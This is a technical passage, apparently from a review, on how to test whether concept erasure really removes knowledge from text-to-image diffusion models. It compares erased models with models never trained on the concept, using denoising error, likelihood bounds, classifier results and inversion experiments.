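The other definitions have a similar problem. A definition based on a list of prompts depends on who writes the list, and one that requires suppression for every prompt depends on the detector used to identify images of the concept. Wang and colleagues assume a perfect detector in their theory, but their experiments use a CLIP model that assigns each image to one of 65 named concepts. The model wrongly detects a target in 0.55% of cases, so it could hardly confirm a much lower failure rate.

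In one evaluation, a model with "dog" erased should still be able to draw related concepts such as "puppy" and "labrador", and a model with "horse" erased should still be able to draw "mare". A labrador is a dog, however, so the judgment of an erasure method depends on where the concept's boundary is drawn. When STEREO erased "dog" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model kept only 1.8% of its original success at drawing the related concepts. This is severe damage if "dog" means only pictures that the classifier labels "dog", but much of it is successful erasure if the concept includes every breed.

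The boundary is even harder to draw for artistic style. Suppose a developer erases Van Gogh's style and must decide whether to remove Edvard Munch's swirling skies too. If the target is the name "Van Gogh", Munch's paintings should be unaffected. Under the formula with $1-p(c\mid x)$, the answer depends on the classifier and the strength $\lambda$. If the classifier gives a Munch painting a 30% probability of being in Van Gogh's style, the painting keeps 70% of its weight at $\lambda=1$ but less than 3% at $\lambda=10$, before rescaling. Under the retraining definition, Munch's own paintings would normally stay in the data, but the developer would still have to decide whether to keep copies and pastiches of Van Gogh's work, and photographs of museum walls where it hangs.

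*Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) notes that when a text prompt describes the unwanted concept, its negation is not one coherent alternative class. "Not Van Gogh" covers Munch, a blank canvas and a photograph of a bus. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) instead treats concepts as a graph and measures how erasing one affects the others. It uses the results to choose a replacement for each erased concept that causes few side effects. Such a graph can show that erasing Van Gogh changes a model's images in the style of Munch, but whether that change is damage or intended depends on what the developer meant to erase.

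## How does a model that never saw the concept behave?

A model never trained on the target concept has no knowledge of it, so anything a probe gets out of the model must come from the probe's input or from what the model learned about other things. This makes it the natural baseline for an erased model. Lu and colleagues write that a model with no knowledge of a concept should not correctly fill in a masked picture of it. That is plausible for *Starry Night*, but churches share walls and roofs with other buildings, so a model might be able to fill in a masked church without having seen one. The only way to find out how well it can do this is to test a model trained without churches.

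Suppose someone does this and gets the following (invented) results. The original model completes the church in 90% of attempts, the erased model in 60% and the never-trained model in 50%. Taken alone, the erased model's 60% suggests that the edit left two-thirds of the ability in place. Measured from the never-trained model's level, the share is much smaller:

$$\frac{s_{\text{erased}}-s_{\text{never-trained}}}{s_{\text{original}}-s_{\text{never-trained}}}=\frac{60-50}{90-50}=0.25$$

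A value near 0 would mean that the probe recovers no more of the concept from the erased model than from a model that never learned it. A negative value would mean that the probe recovers even less, which missing knowledge alone can't explain, so the edit either suppresses the concept or has damaged the model more generally.

### What training without the concept would produce

In theory, the behaviour of a perfectly trained model is easy to write down. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ReTrack*, use this ideal to design a method for removing particular training images from a diffusion model. Given a noisy image $x_t$, a network trained to perfection on the kept data $D_r$ would estimate the clean image as a weighted average of the kept images $a$:

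$$\hat x_0=\sum_{a\in D_r} w_t(a)\,a,\qquad w_t(a)\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,a\|^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

The weights fall exponentially with squared distance, so at low noise the nearest kept image gets nearly all the weight. A lightly noised photograph of a church would turn into the nearest kept image, perhaps a barn under a similar sky.

A network that reached this ideal could only reproduce its training images. Real networks do not reach it, and one trained without churches will generalise from barns and town halls. The formula therefore gives one extreme, and only an experiment can show how far from it a real model ends up.

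The same paper explains why a developer can't get a model that never saw the concept by continuing to train the original model on the kept images, even though the loss is the same as in training from scratch. The noisy images in continued training lie close to the kept images, so the model's response near the removed images hardly changes. The developer has to start again from random weights.

### How filters work, and what gets past them

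The training data also have to lack the concept, and every kind of filter misses something. A caption filter deletes images whose captions contain certain words. Using only this filter would produce a poor reference model, because a picture of a church captioned "our holiday in Spain" would stay in the data. The model could then learn to draw churches without learning the word for them, and an avoidance edit leaves a model in much the same state. An image classifier can catch such pictures, but a strict threshold also discards images that don't show the concept. People can check only a small sample of the filtered data by eye.

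In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) used all three to train Blank Canvas Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained almost entirely on photographs. (The group includes Materzyńska, Gandikota and Bau, who had earlier created ESD.) They excluded a very broad concept, covering paintings, drawings, illustrations and related kinds of art.

The researchers began with SA-1B, a collection of camera images captioned by a vision-language model. A filter on caption words such as "sketch" and "cubism" removed 4.7% of the images. A second filter measured each image's CLIP similarity to 30 art terms and removed another 16.7%, with a threshold meant to exclude even a photograph of a man painting. This left 9.11 million images. One researcher then looked through random samples of 10,000 images from before and after filtering. Some kind of art appeared in 315 images before filtering and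 about 72 afterwards (one count in the paper gives 71). Most of the remaining art was sculptures, logos and installations, with three drawings and no paintings. By comparison, the researchers estimate that 32.9% of the images in the main data set behind Stable Diffusion 1.4, or more than 191 million, contain art.

These leaks are small, but 0.7% of 9.11 million is still about 65,000 images. Finding no paintings in a sample of 10,000 images also doesn't prove that the full set has none. At 95% confidence, it shows only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 images are paintings, so up to 2,700 could remain in the full set.

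Whether that matters depends on how many examples a model needs. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (2024) estimates that text-to-image models begin to imitate a face or an art style recognisably after 200 to 600 training images. If 2,700 paintings did slip through, they would probably be spread over many artists, few of whom would reach that range. Painting in general would be well past it, though a threshold for single styles may not apply to such a broad category. The estimate also covers only recognisable imitation, and fewer images might still leave traces that a stronger probe could detect.

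Related images leak the concept in a different way, because they belong in the training data. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that photographers' choices of composition, lighting and framing can carry stylistic influence. Images of castles would pose a similar problem for a model trained without churches.

Visual knowledge can also enter through the text encoder, even if a developer filters the image generator's training data. Stable Diffusion 1.4's CLIP encoder learned from images as well as captions, so its vector for "Van Gogh" may reflect what his paintings look like. Ren and colleagues therefore used BERT, which was trained only on text. BERT may well encode that Van Gogh painted sunflowers, but it has never processed a picture of them. The researchers also trained the autoencoder from scratch, because a pretrained one would have learned from art.

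### How good Blank Canvas Diffusion is without art

The model uses the same architecture as Stable Diffusion 1.4 apart from its text encoder. Training took 11,432 hours on A100 graphics processors, whereas Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 150,000 hours and 600 million images. The model had a better FID than Stable Diffusion on held-out images from its own data set (12.12 against 17.74, where lower is better), but a clearly worse one on everyday COCO images (23.60 against 12.54). It generates photographs competently but over a narrower range, which complicates every comparison between the two.

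To check that Blank Canvas Diffusion lacked knowledge of art, Ren and colleagues used textual inversion, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and searches for a new word embedding that makes the model reproduce a set of example pictures. Pham and colleagues had used the same technique in 2023 to bring back supposedly erased concepts. Given paintings by Van Gogh, the search found an embedding that produced his style in Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it failed in Blank Canvas Diffusion.

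This is the closest available calibration of that probe. If the search could add a style to any model through the embedding, it should have worked here. Its failure suggests that when an erased model draws a Van Gogh after textual inversion, much of the style was already in the weights. The evidence is thin, because it consists of example pictures for one artist and the experiment did not include an erased model. The two models also have different text encoders, and a search over BERT embeddings might be harder. Running the search for a photographic subject that Blank Canvas Diffusion can certainly draw would help rule that out.

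### How much a few paintings can teach it

Ren and colleagues then taught the model individual styles. For each of 17 artists, they collected between 9 and 50 paintings (about 22 on average) and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the denoising network. Each painting had a caption $c$ describing its content, and a longer version $c^*$ that added "in the style of V* art", where V* is a made-up name for the style. The loss has two parts:

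$$L=\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,c^*)-\epsilon\big\|^2+w\,\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,c)\big\|^2$$

The first part is the ordinary denoising loss on the paintings. The second keeps the adapted model's predictions close to the original model's when the caption doesn't mention the style. With $w = 50$, the model associates the style with its name, so other prompts still produce photographs.

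The adapted model imitated the artists well. Its style score, which measures similarity to the artist's collected paintings, averaged 0.34, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. Stable Diffusion's images matched the prompt's content a little better (0.26 against 0.21). The comparison favored the adapted model because its adapter had trained on the artist's collected paintings, while Stable Diffusion received only the artist's name.

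In a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, participants saw three works by an artist and chose which of two other images matched the style better. They chose the adapted model's image over one from Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name 76.2% of the time. They chose it only 31.5% of the time over an image from Stable Diffusion with StyleAligned, a method that borrows the style of a reference image. Against real paintings, they chose the adapted model's images 17.5% of the time and Stable Diffusion's 11.1% of the time.

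The study rests on 2,242 answers from 42 people. Ren and colleagues started with 88 participants and excluded those who answered in under five seconds or failed a test that asked them to tell a painting from a non-artistic image. The screening was sensible, but it removed more than half of the participants. The comparison with the same kind of adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.4 best isolates the effect of earlier exposure to art. In a related task, restyling existing images, participants rated the two models about equally.

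A model can learn to imitate an artist from a few dozen examples even if it has seen almost no other art. Training for 1,000 steps with five images per step shows the model each painting about 230 times, which may explain why so few are enough. An erased model's quick recovery of a style after fine-tuning is therefore evidence that it retained the knowledge only if a model that never saw the style would learn it more slowly.

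Methods that involve no training gave a very different result. For five of the artists, Ren and colleagues compared their adapter with StyleAligned and StyleID, which take one reference painting and impose its style during sampling:

| Method | What it uses | Style score, Blank Canvas | Style score, Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art adapter | Training on about 15 paintings | 0.35 | 0.21 |
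| StyleAligned | One painting, no training | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| StyleID | One painting, no training | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Only the training-free methods did better on the model trained on art. They seem to rely on knowledge already in the model, while the adapter can supply that knowledge itself. The lower two rows are therefore more useful for testing whether an erased model retains knowledge. Blank Canvas Diffusion's narrower range may partly explain the scores, but a general weakness would not explain why the adapter scored higher on that model than on Stable Diffusion.

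### Stable Diffusion 2.0 as a reference for nudity

Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers removed explicit images from its training data, is the largest filtered model that researchers have compared with an erased one. Gandikota and colleagues ran it on the same I2P prompts as their erased model, ESD-u. The detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4, 417 from version 2.0 (48% fewer) and 134 from ESD-u (83% fewer).

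At face value, the edit removed nudity more thoroughly than retraining did. But if version 2.0 were a true never-trained model, the earlier formula would give

$$\frac{134-417}{796-417}\approx-0.75$$

and a negative value is evidence of suppression or damage, since removing knowledge can't leave a model more ignorant than one that never had it. An edit that only removed what the model had learned about nudity should have ended up near 417.

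But version 2.0 is too poor a reference to support that conclusion. It may have learned nudity from explicit images that the filter missed. It may also combine features from pictures of swimwear, statues and bare shoulders, which the filter would leave in. We can't tell from the count of 417 how much each source contributed. The comparison with version 1.4 also doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because version 2.0 came from a separate training run. Gandikota and colleagues point out that the high cost of such runs makes it hard to link particular changes in the data to changes in what a model can do. They also mention users' reports that the filtering may have harmed image quality.

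Its successor, Stable Diffusion 2.1, presents the same difficulty. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) found that version 2.1 still produced nudity on the I2P prompts, and concluded that simple filtering of a data set is not enough to erase such concepts. But the training data for version 2.1 was filtered less aggressively than that for 2.0, as Gandikota and colleagues note, so this result is weak evidence of what a strict filter would achieve.

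### Retraining on small images

Training a model from scratch without the concept is practical if the images are tiny. CIFAR-10 contains 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes, and a diffusion model for it takes a class label instead of a text prompt. *SalUn* (2023), which introduced an erasure method of the same name, includes a model retrained from scratch without one class, such as airplanes. When given the airplane label, the retrained model generated unrelated images of normal quality. One would expect this if the model's internal vector for that label had kept its random starting value, since no training image used the label. Stable Diffusion behaves similarly when given a meaningless string.

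A separate classifier checked how many images for the forgotten label did not show the forgotten class, and the FID measured the quality of images for the other classes:

| Model | Images without the forgotten class | FID on the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 100% | 11.69 |
| ESD | 100% | 17.37 |
| SalUn | 100% | 11.21 |

SalUn's first figure may be slightly too high. The paper's text mentions a drop of 0.84 percentage points relative to ESD, and *SEMU* (2025), which repeats the comparison, gives 99.20%.

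By these two measures, SalUn is almost indistinguishable from retraining, but its loss is nearly a textbook example of avoidance. It trains the model to make the same prediction for a noisy airplane image whether the label is "airplane" or some other class, while an ordinary denoising loss preserves the remaining classes. SalUn changes only the half of the weights that matter most for denoising airplanes. Nothing in the loss makes airplanes unlikely when the label is absent. If such an edit can match the scores of a model never trained on airplanes, those scores can't show that the edit removed what the retrained model lacks. Testing this would require running both models without a label or giving both half of an airplane image to complete.

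SalUn's experiments also support the argument in *ReTrack* about continued training. The original model could still generate airplanes after fine-tuning on the other nine classes. Gradient ascent instead damaged the classes it was supposed to keep.

A model may lose little when particular images are missing from its training data. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers deleted a random tenth of an image classifier's training pictures and retrained it. The new classifier labelled about 95% of the deleted pictures correctly, close to its 94% on ordinary test images. It had seen neither group in training, but it had seen thousands of similar pictures. Likewise, deleting one photographer's churches from a large data set would probably leave a model just as able to draw churches.

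*PruneForget* (2026) retrained CIFAR-10 diffusion models without a class and then pruned them, deleting the less important parts of each network. On average, a classifier did not detect the class in 98.39% of the images generated for the forgotten label. It reported the class in the other 1.6%, although the models had never seen it, perhaps by mistake or because some trucks look like cars. The same rate in an erased model would not be evidence of retained knowledge, though a tester who expected zero might think it was.

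### Why the full comparison is missing

No published study appears to have run the same probes on an erased model and a model never trained on the concept at anything near the scale of Stable Diffusion. Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, explain why they did not attempt even a simpler comparison of outputs. Most papers judge side effects by how much an erased model's images differ from the original model's. Fuchi and Takagi object that the original's images are not necessarily correct, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 already draws Tokyo Tower wrongly. They would prefer to use a retrained model as the ground truth, but could not afford to train one. They also could not have reproduced the whole system, because CLIP's training data are not public.

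If each reference model took as much compute as Blank Canvas Diffusion, training one for each of the ten object classes in the original ESD experiments would take about 114,000 A100 hours. Even the CIFAR-10 model in *PruneForget*, which generates images of only 32×32 pixels, took 398,622 seconds to train, or more than four and a half days. *SalUn* has no retrained baseline for its Stable Diffusion experiments because retraining takes so much compute.

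One run per concept may not be enough either. *Machine Unlearning*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2024), lists the randomness of training among the field's main difficulties, because two models trained on the same data can differ. Little is known about how large these differences are for diffusion models. In *PruneForget*, the retrained models' FID varied by 0.63 around an average of 16.73, but those models had different classes removed, so the spread reflects both the class removed and the randomness of training. SalUn's apparent advantage of 0.48 over retraining is smaller than this spread. The retrained baselines in the two papers also differ by 5 points, nearly as much as ESD differed from retraining in the first paper. Pruning may account for some of this gap, but it would be unwise to conclude much from an erased model's distance from a single retrained one.

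A smaller experiment with better-matched models might be feasible. It would need one model trained on photographs, a second trained in the same way on photographs and paintings, and a copy of the second after concept erasure. All three would share a text encoder and a training schedule, which Blank Canvas Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 1.4 do not. Researchers could then run every probe on all three.

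Even a model that never saw a concept might compose it from familiar parts, but there is little direct evidence on how often this happens. Ren and colleagues used data attribution, which estimates which training images contributed most to a generated picture. For an image in Picasso's style, the top five were all among the example paintings, but for images in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, they were photographs. Photographs evidently supply some of the material for an imitation. But the adapters had already learned from those artists' paintings, and attribution is only approximate, so this does not show that the model could have composed the styles without having learned from them.

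Until someone measures this, a tester who describes a church to an erased model without naming it should give the same description to a model never trained on churches. If the erased model generates more churches, only the excess should count as evidence of retained knowledge.

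## Does denoising error on concept images show what an erased model knows?

Most tests of erasure judge the pictures that a model generates. A more direct test adds noise to a real photograph of the erased concept, such as a church, runs the erased model on the result and measures the error of its noise prediction. This error bounds how unlikely the photograph is under the model. With the null prompt, the test therefore bears on the unconditional likelihood, which destroying the model's knowledge of the concept is supposed to lower. The test takes little compute, but hardly anyone has tried it on an erased text-to-image model.

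### From denoising error to likelihood

The probability that a diffusion model assigns to an image $x_0$ is a total over every denoising trajectory that could end there, which is too many to compute. Researchers instead average over the trajectories that come from adding noise to the image, a process written $q$. This gives a lower bound:

$$\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_q\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}\mid c)}{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\right]$$

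As in the derivation of concept ablation, the logarithm becomes a sum over steps, and nearly every term reduces to a squared error. With the sign reversed, the result is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is higher for less likely images:

$$-\log p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\;\le\;\sum_{t=2}^{T} w_t\,\mathbb E_\epsilon\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\big\|^2-\mathbb E_q\log p_\theta(x_0\mid x_1,c)+C,\qquad w_t=\frac{(1-\alpha_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

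The constant $C$ doesn't depend on the prompt. For Stable Diffusion, $x_0$ is the latent, not the pixels.

The weights strongly favour low noise. In Ho and colleagues' original noise schedule, an error at level 10 counts about 13 times as much as the same error at level 500. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, drop the term for the last step and set every weight to 1. They use uniform weights, as in training, because other weights made their results worse. Their average is no longer a true bound, although they treat it as one.

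Some studies compute the likelihood directly instead of bounding it. They treat the deterministic sampler as an invertible map from noise to images, then combine the density of the noise with how much the map stretches or squeezes space.

### The test with three prompts

The tester needs photographs of churches that were not used in the edit, and measures the denoising error on each at many noise levels under three prompts: "a photo of a church", the null prompt, and a neutral description such as "a building on a hill". The neutral description is needed because some edits, such as UCE with the null prompt on its preserve list, protect the null prediction. Repeating the measurements on photographs of barns shows whether the edit has damaged the model more generally. The tester scores each prediction separately, so guidance does not affect the results.

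The tester should reuse the same noise for every prompt and every model. Li and colleagues found that the error for one image and one prompt varies so much between noise samples that even thousands of samples can't reliably separate two classes. The difference in error between two prompts varies much less when both are tested on the same noise.

Avoidance predicts a higher error under the target prompt only. Destruction predicts a higher error under the null prompt and the neutral description as well. For ESD, avoidance even predicts the size of the increase. Write $d$ for the original model's prediction for "church" minus its null prediction. Perfect training at the standard strength replaces the prompted prediction with that prediction minus $2d$. If the original prediction was the best possible one for church images, its remaining error is uncorrelated with $d$, and the average errors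 are

$$E_{\text{null}}=E_{\text{church}}+\mathbb E\|d\|^2,\qquad E_{\text{ESD}}=E_{\text{church}}+4\,\mathbb E\|d\|^2$$

The error under "church" should therefore rise by four times the original gap between the two prompts, while the null error stays the same. The invented figures below illustrate this with the average squared error per latent value, in thousandths, at a middle noise level.

| Model (illustrative figures) | Church photos, "church" | Church photos, null prompt | Church photos, neutral description | Barn photos, null prompt |
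|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 140 | 144 | 142 | 143 |
| Erased by ESD, pure avoidance | 156 | 144 | 142 | 143 |
| Erased by destruction | 147 | 151 | 149 | 145 |
| Never trained on churches | 151 | 151 | 149 | 143 |

Training on churches lowered the original model's null error on them by only 7 points compared with the never-trained model. This reduction remains in full after the avoidance edit but disappears after the destructive edit.

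### What a diffusion classifier would show

Li and colleagues turned the same measurement into an image classifier. Given an image and a list of possible labels, it computes the average error $E_i$ under each label's prompt and picks the label with the lowest. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c_i\mid x)\approx\frac{e^{-E_i}}{\sum_j e^{-E_j}}$$

The method needs no extra training. With a diffusion model trained on ImageNet's class labels, it classified 79.1% of test images correctly.

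Such a classifier could easily mislead when applied to an erased model. It uses only the differences in error between prompts, which correspond to the multiplier in the earlier worked example, not to how likely churches are without a prompt. In the table, the ESD model has a higher error on church photographs with the prompt "church" than with no prompt, so the classifier would stop recognising churches even though the null prediction is as accurate on them as before. After the destructive edit, "church" still gives the lowest error of the three prompts, so the classifier could still recognise churches even though the model now assigns them low probability. After the two-dimensional UCE edit that swapped "church" and "barn", the classifier would label churches as barns, as confidently as it labelled them correctly before.

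Designers of erasure methods have used these classifiers for a different purpose. Miao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SDErasure*, use one to find the few noise levels that generating a concept depends on, then edit the model at those levels. Their main result is that FID, a measure of image quality, fell from 9.51 to 6.74. *Inference Time Concept Removal Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* also estimates a concept's presence from noise predictions, but warns that signals based on posterior odds can be brittle when prompts combine several concepts.

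### The few direct measurements

The best measurements come from research on deleting single training images. Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (*Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, 2025) trained a small model that takes no prompts on handwritten digits, plus one picture of a T-shirt that made up 1% of the data. They then tried to remove the T-shirt from the model and computed the picture's likelihood with the deterministic sampler. They also retrained the model without the picture, which provides a baseline for comparison that studies of Stable Diffusion lack.

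The paper's method, SISS, combines ordinary training on the kept images with gradient ascent on the removed one. A setting $\lambda$ controls how often SISS trains on noisy versions of the removed image. Naive deletion continues training on only the kept images.

| Model | T-shirts among 30,720 samples | NLL of the T-shirt | Inception score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74% | 1.00 | 9.6 |
| Retrained without the T-shirt | 0% | 6.17 | 9.6 |
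| Naive deletion | 0.04% | 1.19 | 9.5 |
| SISS, $\lambda=0$ | 0.003% | 1.04 | 9.4 |
| SISS, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0% | 8.09 | 9.2 |
| Gradient ascent | Not reported | 15.79 | 1.3 |

Naive deletion made T-shirts about 18 times rarer, which looks fairly successful by sample count alone, but it closed only 4% of the NLL gap between the original and the retrained model. SISS with $\lambda=0$ assigned the T-shirt a higher likelihood than naive deletion did, even though it produced fewer T-shirts.

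The scale of the NLL may be part of the explanation. If the figures are in bits per pixel, the customary unit, making a 28 × 28 image 250 times less likely raises its NLL by only about 0.01 bits per pixel, or 8 bits in total. Rounding could then hide a change that users would certainly notice. The likelihood of one exact image also differs from the chance of generating something that looks like it.

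Gradient ascent and SISS with $\lambda=0.5$ both gave the T-shirt a higher NLL than the retrained model did. Not knowing the T-shirt accounts for an NLL of only about 6, so the rest must come from active suppression or from damage. For gradient ascent, damage is the most likely cause, because its Inception score collapsed.

The differences were smaller for faces. When Alberti and colleagues removed six celebrity photographs, one at a time, from a model trained on 30,000 faces, their average NLL rose from 1.257 to 1.442 with SISS and to 6.844 with gradient ascent, which again ruined the images. Naive deletion, which continued training on the other faces, lowered it to 1.240, making the photographs it was meant to remove slightly more likely. This experiment did not include a retrained model, which might well have assigned the missing faces an NLL close to the original's, since faces resemble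 one another more than a T-shirt resembles a digit.

Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization*, deleted 50 faces one after another from the same kind of model. They count a higher negative log-likelihood (NLL) as better unlearning, but warn that good scores can coincide with severe damage to the generated images. Gradient ascent reached an NLL of 18.48 with an FID of 441 (lower FID is better), while their own method reached an NLL of 2.34 with an FID of 25.5.

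A related test uses a model's loss to infer which images it was trained on. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, ran this test after edits to several generative models, including one that made a diffusion transformer draw golden retrievers in place of labradors. The edits did not change how well the loss identified training images. The loss on the removed images may have barely changed, or the test may have been too weak to detect a change. Either way, the result shows that a test based on loss can miss a large change in what a model draws.

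None of these experiments compares prompts on an erased text-to-image model, and that comparison appears to be missing from the literature. *Erasing Undesirable Influence in Diffusion Models* (Wu, Le and colleagues, 2024) comes close, because its method, EraseDiff, directly trains the noise predictions on images of the concept. But on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the paper evaluates EraseDiff by scoring generated pictures with FID, CLIP and image classifiers. The preprint by Lu and colleagues defines destruction by likelihood, but its probes also score generated pictures.

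Computing time can't be the reason. Li and colleagues identified the breed in one pet photograph in 18 seconds on a consumer graphics card, using roughly 2,000 noise predictions. At that speed, 1,000 noise samples for each of the three prompts would take under half a minute per photograph.

### Where the inference can fail

Low error at low noise is weak evidence that a model knows what churches look like. When a photograph is almost clean, the network mainly has to distinguish noise from details such as brickwork, which it could have learned from barns. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (Park and Park, 2025) collects estimates of where the stages of denoising begin and end. On a scale of 1,000 noise levels, coarse content takes shape above roughly level 500 to 800, and below about level 100 to 260 the model only refines details. Li and colleagues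 likewise found that their classifier identified pets best near level 500. Testers should report the error at each noise level, because the bound gives the most weight to low noise levels, which matter least here.

A high error at low noise is no more informative. Park and Park found unwanted fine-grained components in the output for the removed images after unlearning, and these would raise the error even if the model had retained the images' content. They also measured the size of the loss gradient on removed faces after SISS and found the largest change at middle noise levels, where one would look for a loss of content.

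Likelihood is also a poor measure of familiarity, because generative models can assign high likelihood to images unlike any they were trained on, particularly smooth and simple ones. A church in thick fog is nearly all grey, so almost any competent denoiser will predict its noise well, while a sharp photograph of a familiar church covered in carving may get a much higher error. Mandal and Gottwald note a similar problem in variational autoencoders, another kind of image generator, where a low loss doesn't necessarily mean an image was in the training data. Comparing models on the same photographs avoids much of this problem, but it remains when comparing a single model's errors on churches and barns.

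An unchanged null error still makes it hard to argue that the edit destroyed the concept, provided a never-trained model does clearly worse on the same photographs at middle and high noise. A raised null error is much more ambiguous, because a tiny change in the output can change the likelihood enormously. A latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 values, so if the squared error rises by 0.001 per value at every noise level, the likelihood bound worsens by about 100 natural-log units, which corresponds to a likelihood about $10^{43}$ times lower.

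Such a change need not alter anything the model has learned about churches. Suppose an edit leaves every feature intact but makes the last layer enlarge the predicted noise by 9% whenever the image contains a church. In the illustrative table, this would raise the original model's three errors on church photographs from 140, 144 and 142 to 147, 151 and 149, the same figures as in the row for destruction. Yet dividing the output by 1.09 would restore the original model. The example is plausible because Alberti and colleagues observe that gradient ascent increases the magnitude of the predicted noise.

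A tester can check for this shift by fitting one scaling factor per noise level on half of the church photographs and remeasuring the error on the other half. If the error falls back to the original model's level, the erased model still had the knowledge. A more complicated shift would need a correction with more adjustable numbers, and with enough of them the correction could itself learn about churches from the photographs used to fit it.

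## Does regenerating an image from recovered noise prove retained knowledge?

Regenerating an image from recovered noise is weaker evidence that an erased model retains a concept than it looks. The tester takes a picture of a church, runs the erased model's sampler backwards to find starting noise that leads to it (inversion), and then runs the model forwards from that noise. Erased models usually return the church, but a network with random weights can often return its target picture too, and a model trained only on dogs reconstructs churches about as accurately as dogs.

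### Why almost every image has a seed

A sampler that adds no fresh noise turns each starting point, or seed, into exactly one image. Rearranging one of its steps gives the relation between a latent $z_{t-1}$ and the noisier latent $z_t$ that came before it:

$$z_t = a_t\,z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)$$

The noise schedule fixes the numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$. Inversion starts with the encoded picture $z_0$ and solves the equation for each noisier latent in turn, ending with the seed $z_T$. Solving for $z_t$ is difficult because the network takes $z_t$ as input, so it appears on both sides of the equation. Ordinary inversion uses the network's prediction for $z_{t-1}$ instead. The two latents are similar, but the small errors add up over the steps. More careful methods correct each $z_t$ until the equation holds.

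This equation can have a solution even if the network has no knowledge of what the picture shows. If a small change in $z_t$ always changes the last term by less than $z_t$ changed, the equation has exactly one solution for every $z_{t-1}$. Short steps make $b_t$ small, so a smooth enough network meets this condition however it was trained. A seed then exists for a picture of a church, a page of text or a scrambled photograph. Researchers therefore need to check whether the seed resembles noise that the sampler might actually draw.

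### What typical noise looks like

Stable Diffusion 1.4 starts from 16,384 independent Gaussian values. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a seed depends only on its length:

$$\mathrm{NLL}(z)=\frac{16384}{2}\ln(2\pi)+\frac{1}{2}\|z\|^2\approx 15{,}056+\frac{1}{2}\|z\|^2$$

A random draw has an average squared length of 16,384, so its negative log-likelihood (NLL) averages about 23,248 nats (natural-log units), with a standard deviation of about 91 nats. Nearly all draws have a length between 125 and 131.

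The all-zero vector has an NLL of 15,056. Its density is about $10^{3558}$ times that of a typical draw, yet the sampler will never draw anything like it, because there is so little space near zero compared with that at length 128. Rusanovsky and colleagues got a poor image when they gave the model a zero vector with the prompt "cat", so they judge a seed by how close its NLL is to that of genuine noise rather than by how low it is.

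This comparison is limited too, because the NLL can reveal that a seed has the wrong length but not whether it already contains the picture. When the latent of a church photograph is rescaled to length 128, its NLL becomes 23,248, the same as typical noise, although it is still a picture of a church.

### The first large test

Rusanovsky and colleagues applied inversion to versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited with nine erasure methods. The edits covered six concepts, though not every method was available for every concept. They gave the model each image's caption during inversion and used everyday photographs from COCO for comparison.

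PSNR measures the accuracy of the reconstructions on a logarithmic scale, where higher is better. At 25 dB, the typical pixel error is about 6% of the full range. The lowest average for any combination of method and concept was 27.3 dB.

Their second measure is the relative distance defined earlier, the ratio of the concept seeds' distance from genuine noise to that of the COCO seeds. It is meant to be high after forgetting. The paper gives 2.49 as the highest value, for parachutes after ESD, though its detailed results have 2.43. Those results also include the unedited model:

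| Concept | PSNR, original | PSNR, ESD | Relative distance, original | Relative distance, ESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.2 | 34.2 | 1.37 | 1.45 |
| Van Gogh | 27.6 | 27.3 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| Church | 28.7 | 28.8 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| Garbage truck | 29.0 | 28.9 | 1.98 | 1.86 |
| Parachute | 32.5 | 32.5 | 2.17 | 2.43 |
| Tench (a fish) | 31.4 | 31.4 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Before any erasure, the original model already had a relative distance of 2.17 on parachutes, so most of that distance evidently comes from differences between parachute pictures and COCO photographs. Erasure with ESD changed the relative distance only slightly, and lowered it for three of the six concepts.

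Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the erased models retain knowledge of the concepts. The figures fit that conclusion, but they would be similar if the test hardly depended on that knowledge. The paper doesn't test a model that was never trained on parachutes, and such a model might also score about 32 dB and 2.2.

The seeds are also less ordinary than the ratio suggests. For parachutes after ESD, the ratio of 2.43 compares distances of 386,000 and 159,000, which are far too large to be average shifts between NLLs near 23,000. They appear to be squared. Their square roots are 621 and 399 nats, or about seven and four standard deviations of the NLL for genuine noise, so even the seeds of everyday photographs are, as a group, clearly different from random draws. The ratio of the square roots is only 1.56.

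The ratio of the distances also doesn't show their direction. The seeds of Van Gogh pictures and COCO photographs differ more from each other than either group differs from genuine noise, which suggests that the two groups lie on opposite sides of the noise. The ratio can also fall because an edit disturbed the seeds of other images. EraseDiff scored 0.54 on nudity, compared with 1.37 for the original model, because it moved the seeds of everyday photographs even further from typical noise than the seeds of nude images.

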